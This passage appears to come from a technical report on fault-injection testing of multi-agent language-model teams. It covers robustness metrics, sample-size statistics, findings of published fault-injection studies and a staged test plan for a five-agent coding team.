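The share $\rho$ distinguishes a team that recovers from most of its faults from one that meets few faults, which completion rates don't do. Kannan and Parker also measure efficiency, the share of robots' time on completed tasks that goes to normal work rather than diagnosis or recovery. They measure learning as the difference in $P$ between a system that learns from its faults and one that doesn't. A tester could measure learning in a language-model team by injecting the same failures with and without notes from earlier recoveries.

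The overall score is less useful. The penalty grows with the square of the number of failed attempts when no faults are recovered, so it discourages retries. The score also depends on how long the experiment lasts. In a test with real robots, 60% to 90% of deployments succeeded, depending on the surroundings, but the score was −5.4 on a scale with a maximum of 1, because the calculation multiplied the costs by all 61 attempts and counted the value of each task only once.

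One of the paper's hypothetical examples also appears to contain an error. It gives a team with no fault tolerance a score of 0.5, and a team that reassigns tasks 0.4, when half of ten equally valuable tasks meet a fault. The formula gives the first team 0, which reverses the ranking. A tester should therefore report the components of the score separately.

Such measures are also useful for comparing teams with and without a coordinator. Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert (2023), in *Swarm Performance Indicators*, note that people assume swarms are more robust than centrally controlled teams, although there are few quantitative measures of this. The measures they developed apply to both kinds of team.

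### How many runs are enough

Small tests leave wide margins of error. The MURDOCH trials had 36 successes in 40 when all four conditions are combined, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 97%. A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a team has no failures in $n$ independent runs, the upper 95% limit on its true failure rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

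As with the 60 checked results in the sampling example earlier, 60 runs without a failure still allow a true rate of nearly 5%.

Comparing two designs takes more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each design needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| Success rates to tell apart | Runs needed for each design |
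|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 17 |
| 70% and 90% | 59 |
| 80% and 90% | 197 |
| 85% and 90% | 683 |

These numbers assume independent runs. Running the same job ten times gives less information than running ten different jobs, because an easy job tends to succeed every time. If each job runs $m$ times and results on the same job have correlation $r$, then $n$ runs are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

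independent ones. With 20 jobs, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.3, 200 runs are worth about 54.

In Xu's second experiment, simpler systems duplicated actions in 66 of 100 trials and the full system in none. The trials reused only 12 cases, so the sample is much smaller than it seems. The full system did better on eight cases and tied on four. If each case counts as one observation, the probability of so large a difference by chance is about 0.008, or about 0.10 after allowing for 13 comparisons. If the trials were independent, it would be below $10^{-19}$. The mechanism still makes a real effect very plausible.

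### What fault-injection studies have found

Agents seem to have more trouble with damaged information than with obvious errors. *AgentCheck* (2026) altered the replies that five agent set-ups received from their tools. The set-ups passed 184 of 200 tests when the tool failed to run properly, but only 95 of 200 when the data was faulty. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in teams. When part of a message was missing, 76.2% of the resulting failures were not immediately visible, whereas all failures were visible at once when the final evidence never arrived.

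AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes a tool that disrupts replies from the model service in 65 ways, including server errors, timeouts and text cut to 30% of its length. Cutting the text did the most harm and was correctly diagnosed only 4.3% of the time. Server errors did less harm because the agents' software detected them and retried. A test that only shuts agents down may therefore miss the most harmful failures.

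A team's structure also affects how well it withstands faults. In AgentChaos's programming tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a team that passes work along a fixed sequence lost 41 to 49 percentage points on average, depending on the set of problems, while three other designs lost 12 to 25. In the project page's figures, the fixed sequence came last with all four models tested, but the order of the other three designs changed, which contradicts the page's claim that the ranking is the same with every model. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 kinds of fault into three systems and found that designs that repeatedly review their work withstood over 40% of the faults that made a linear sequence collapse.

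Zhou and colleagues report the largest effect of structure. Under communication faults, one of their designs completed 53.0% of tasks and the other two about 3%. The successful design sent the worker's evidence to the final decision-maker by a second route, and the fault injector disturbed only the first. The comparison shows that a second route helps when the fault doesn't affect it, and the same condition applies to duplicate agents. The scoring also made the other designs look worse, because some tasks required the right evidence as well as the right answer.

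Using a stronger model does not reliably make a team more robust. Jia and colleagues found that advanced models were more vulnerable to corrupted instructions because they followed them more strictly. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compared two models under faults based on problems reported in 1,774 open-source projects. The larger model did not keep a higher percentage of its normal score than the smaller one. Both models came from the same family, so the result may not extend to others.

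He and colleagues warn that in such tests, an agent that believes a false "success" may never have seen evidence against it. In 44 runs, an agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence eventually appeared. The evidence came before the agent first used the affected fact in only 17 of those runs. In the other 27, the agent had not ignored a warning, although it had failed to look for one in time. A tester should therefore log when contrary evidence reaches each agent.

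Other studies test more kinds of faults. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects ten kinds, including slow messages between agents, to test whether people or programs can diagnose them from records of the run. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) flips two bits in one of a model's stored numbers and leaves them flipped for the whole run. In a team, every agent that used that copy of the model would share the fault.

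The table compares this work with the six basic failures and two failures that affect the whole team. The last column lists cases that seem to have no published results.

| Failure | Closest tests | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Kill | Xu crashes the software that runs an agent's actions; Zhao and colleagues remove agents in a simulated home | A successor continuing a dead coder's half-finished work |
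| Stall | AgentChaos makes model calls time out | A stuck agent that keeps sending heartbeats |
| Slow down | *When Agentic Executions Fail* delays tools and messages | Whether moving a straggler's tasks helps |
| Lose messages | Zhou and colleagues discard requests, observations and evidence | Teams that divide a job among many workers |
| Report false completion | He and colleagues make a tool report a change that never happened | Whether a team reopens and reassigns the task |
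| Return after absence | Zhao and colleagues bring a lost agent back | A returning coder whose task has a new owner |
| Loss of the coordinator | None | Whether a new lead can continue the old plan |
| Common-cause failure | AgentChaos makes every model call fail | Recovery of a whole team after an outage |

Xu also used recorded model responses, so those tests show whether the software recovers but not whether a language model carries on sensibly afterwards.

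### A test plan for a five-agent coding team

Some tools already exist for testing a team of coding agents, such as a lead, three coders and a reviewer that all run the same model and share a repository. Bernstein's *Chaos engineering* is the manual for a coding-agent coordinator that can kill an agent partway through a task, simulate a limit on model calls, delete a file from an agent's working copy or fill the disk. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that can delay a planner's handoff to a coder and mark the delay in the team's records.

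The designer should write down what counts as a pass before the first run, as AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends. The limits below are examples.

| Injected failure | Moment | The team passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a coder | After its first edit, before it saves | A successor starts within 5 minutes and finishes the task |
| Stall a coder | Halfway through its task | The lead reassigns the task within 50 minutes |
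| Slow a coder's replies tenfold | From the start of its task | The job still meets its deadline |
| Lose a coder's result | When it reports to the lead | The lead finds the finished work without having it redone |
| Discard a coder's upload | When it finishes | The task reopens before anyone builds on it |
| Pause a coder, then resume it | After its successor's first upload | The repository rejects its outdated changes |
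| Kill the lead | After it has assigned half the tasks | A new lead continues without assigning any task twice |
| Cut off the model service for 10 minutes | While all three coders are working | All five agents resume, with no saved work lost |

The first stage tests each failure on 20 different jobs, for a total of 160 runs. If a flaw affects at least 15% of runs, 20 runs have at least a 96% chance of revealing it. At \$10 per agent, as in Carlini's project, this stage costs about \$8,000. The designer should fix the major defects it finds before paying for precise comparisons.

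In the second stage, the designer runs each of 200 new jobs in five ways: the team without a failure, the team with reassignment after a failure, the team with a full restart after the same failure, one agent without a failure, and one agent with a failure. The designer should choose failures in proportion to how often they appear in the team's logs. Each set of 200 team runs costs about \$10,000. If restarting works as well as reassignment, the designer can keep the team and remove the reassignment software.

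The comparison with one agent has to allow for how often failures happen in normal use. If $q$ is the chance of a failure during a job, $S_0$ the completion rate without one and $S_1$ the rate with one, the overall completion rate is

$$S = (1-q)S_0 + qS_1$$

In this example, each agent has a 2% chance of failing in any hour, and the deadline allows time for recovery.

| | Five agents | One agent |
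|---|---|---|
| Time for the job | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Total working time | 10 agent-hours | 6 agent-hours |
| Chance of at least one failure | 18% | 11% |
| Completion rate without a failure | 88% | 85% |
| Completion rate with a failure | 60% | 80% |
| Overall completion rate | 83% | 84% |

The team does better than a single agent when nothing fails, but it has more chances to fail and recovers less well. The designer should use a single agent instead if it finishes at least as many jobs by the deadline and uses fewer tokens per finished job.

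A narrow lead is also not enough to justify using the team, since a team takes more software and usually more tokens. Suppose that, of 200 jobs run under conditions that match normal use, 24 finish only with the team and 16 only with the single agent. The team is ahead by 4 percentage points, but if the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 27% of the time. Here the designer should use one agent unless the work is too urgent to wait for a single agent to finish.
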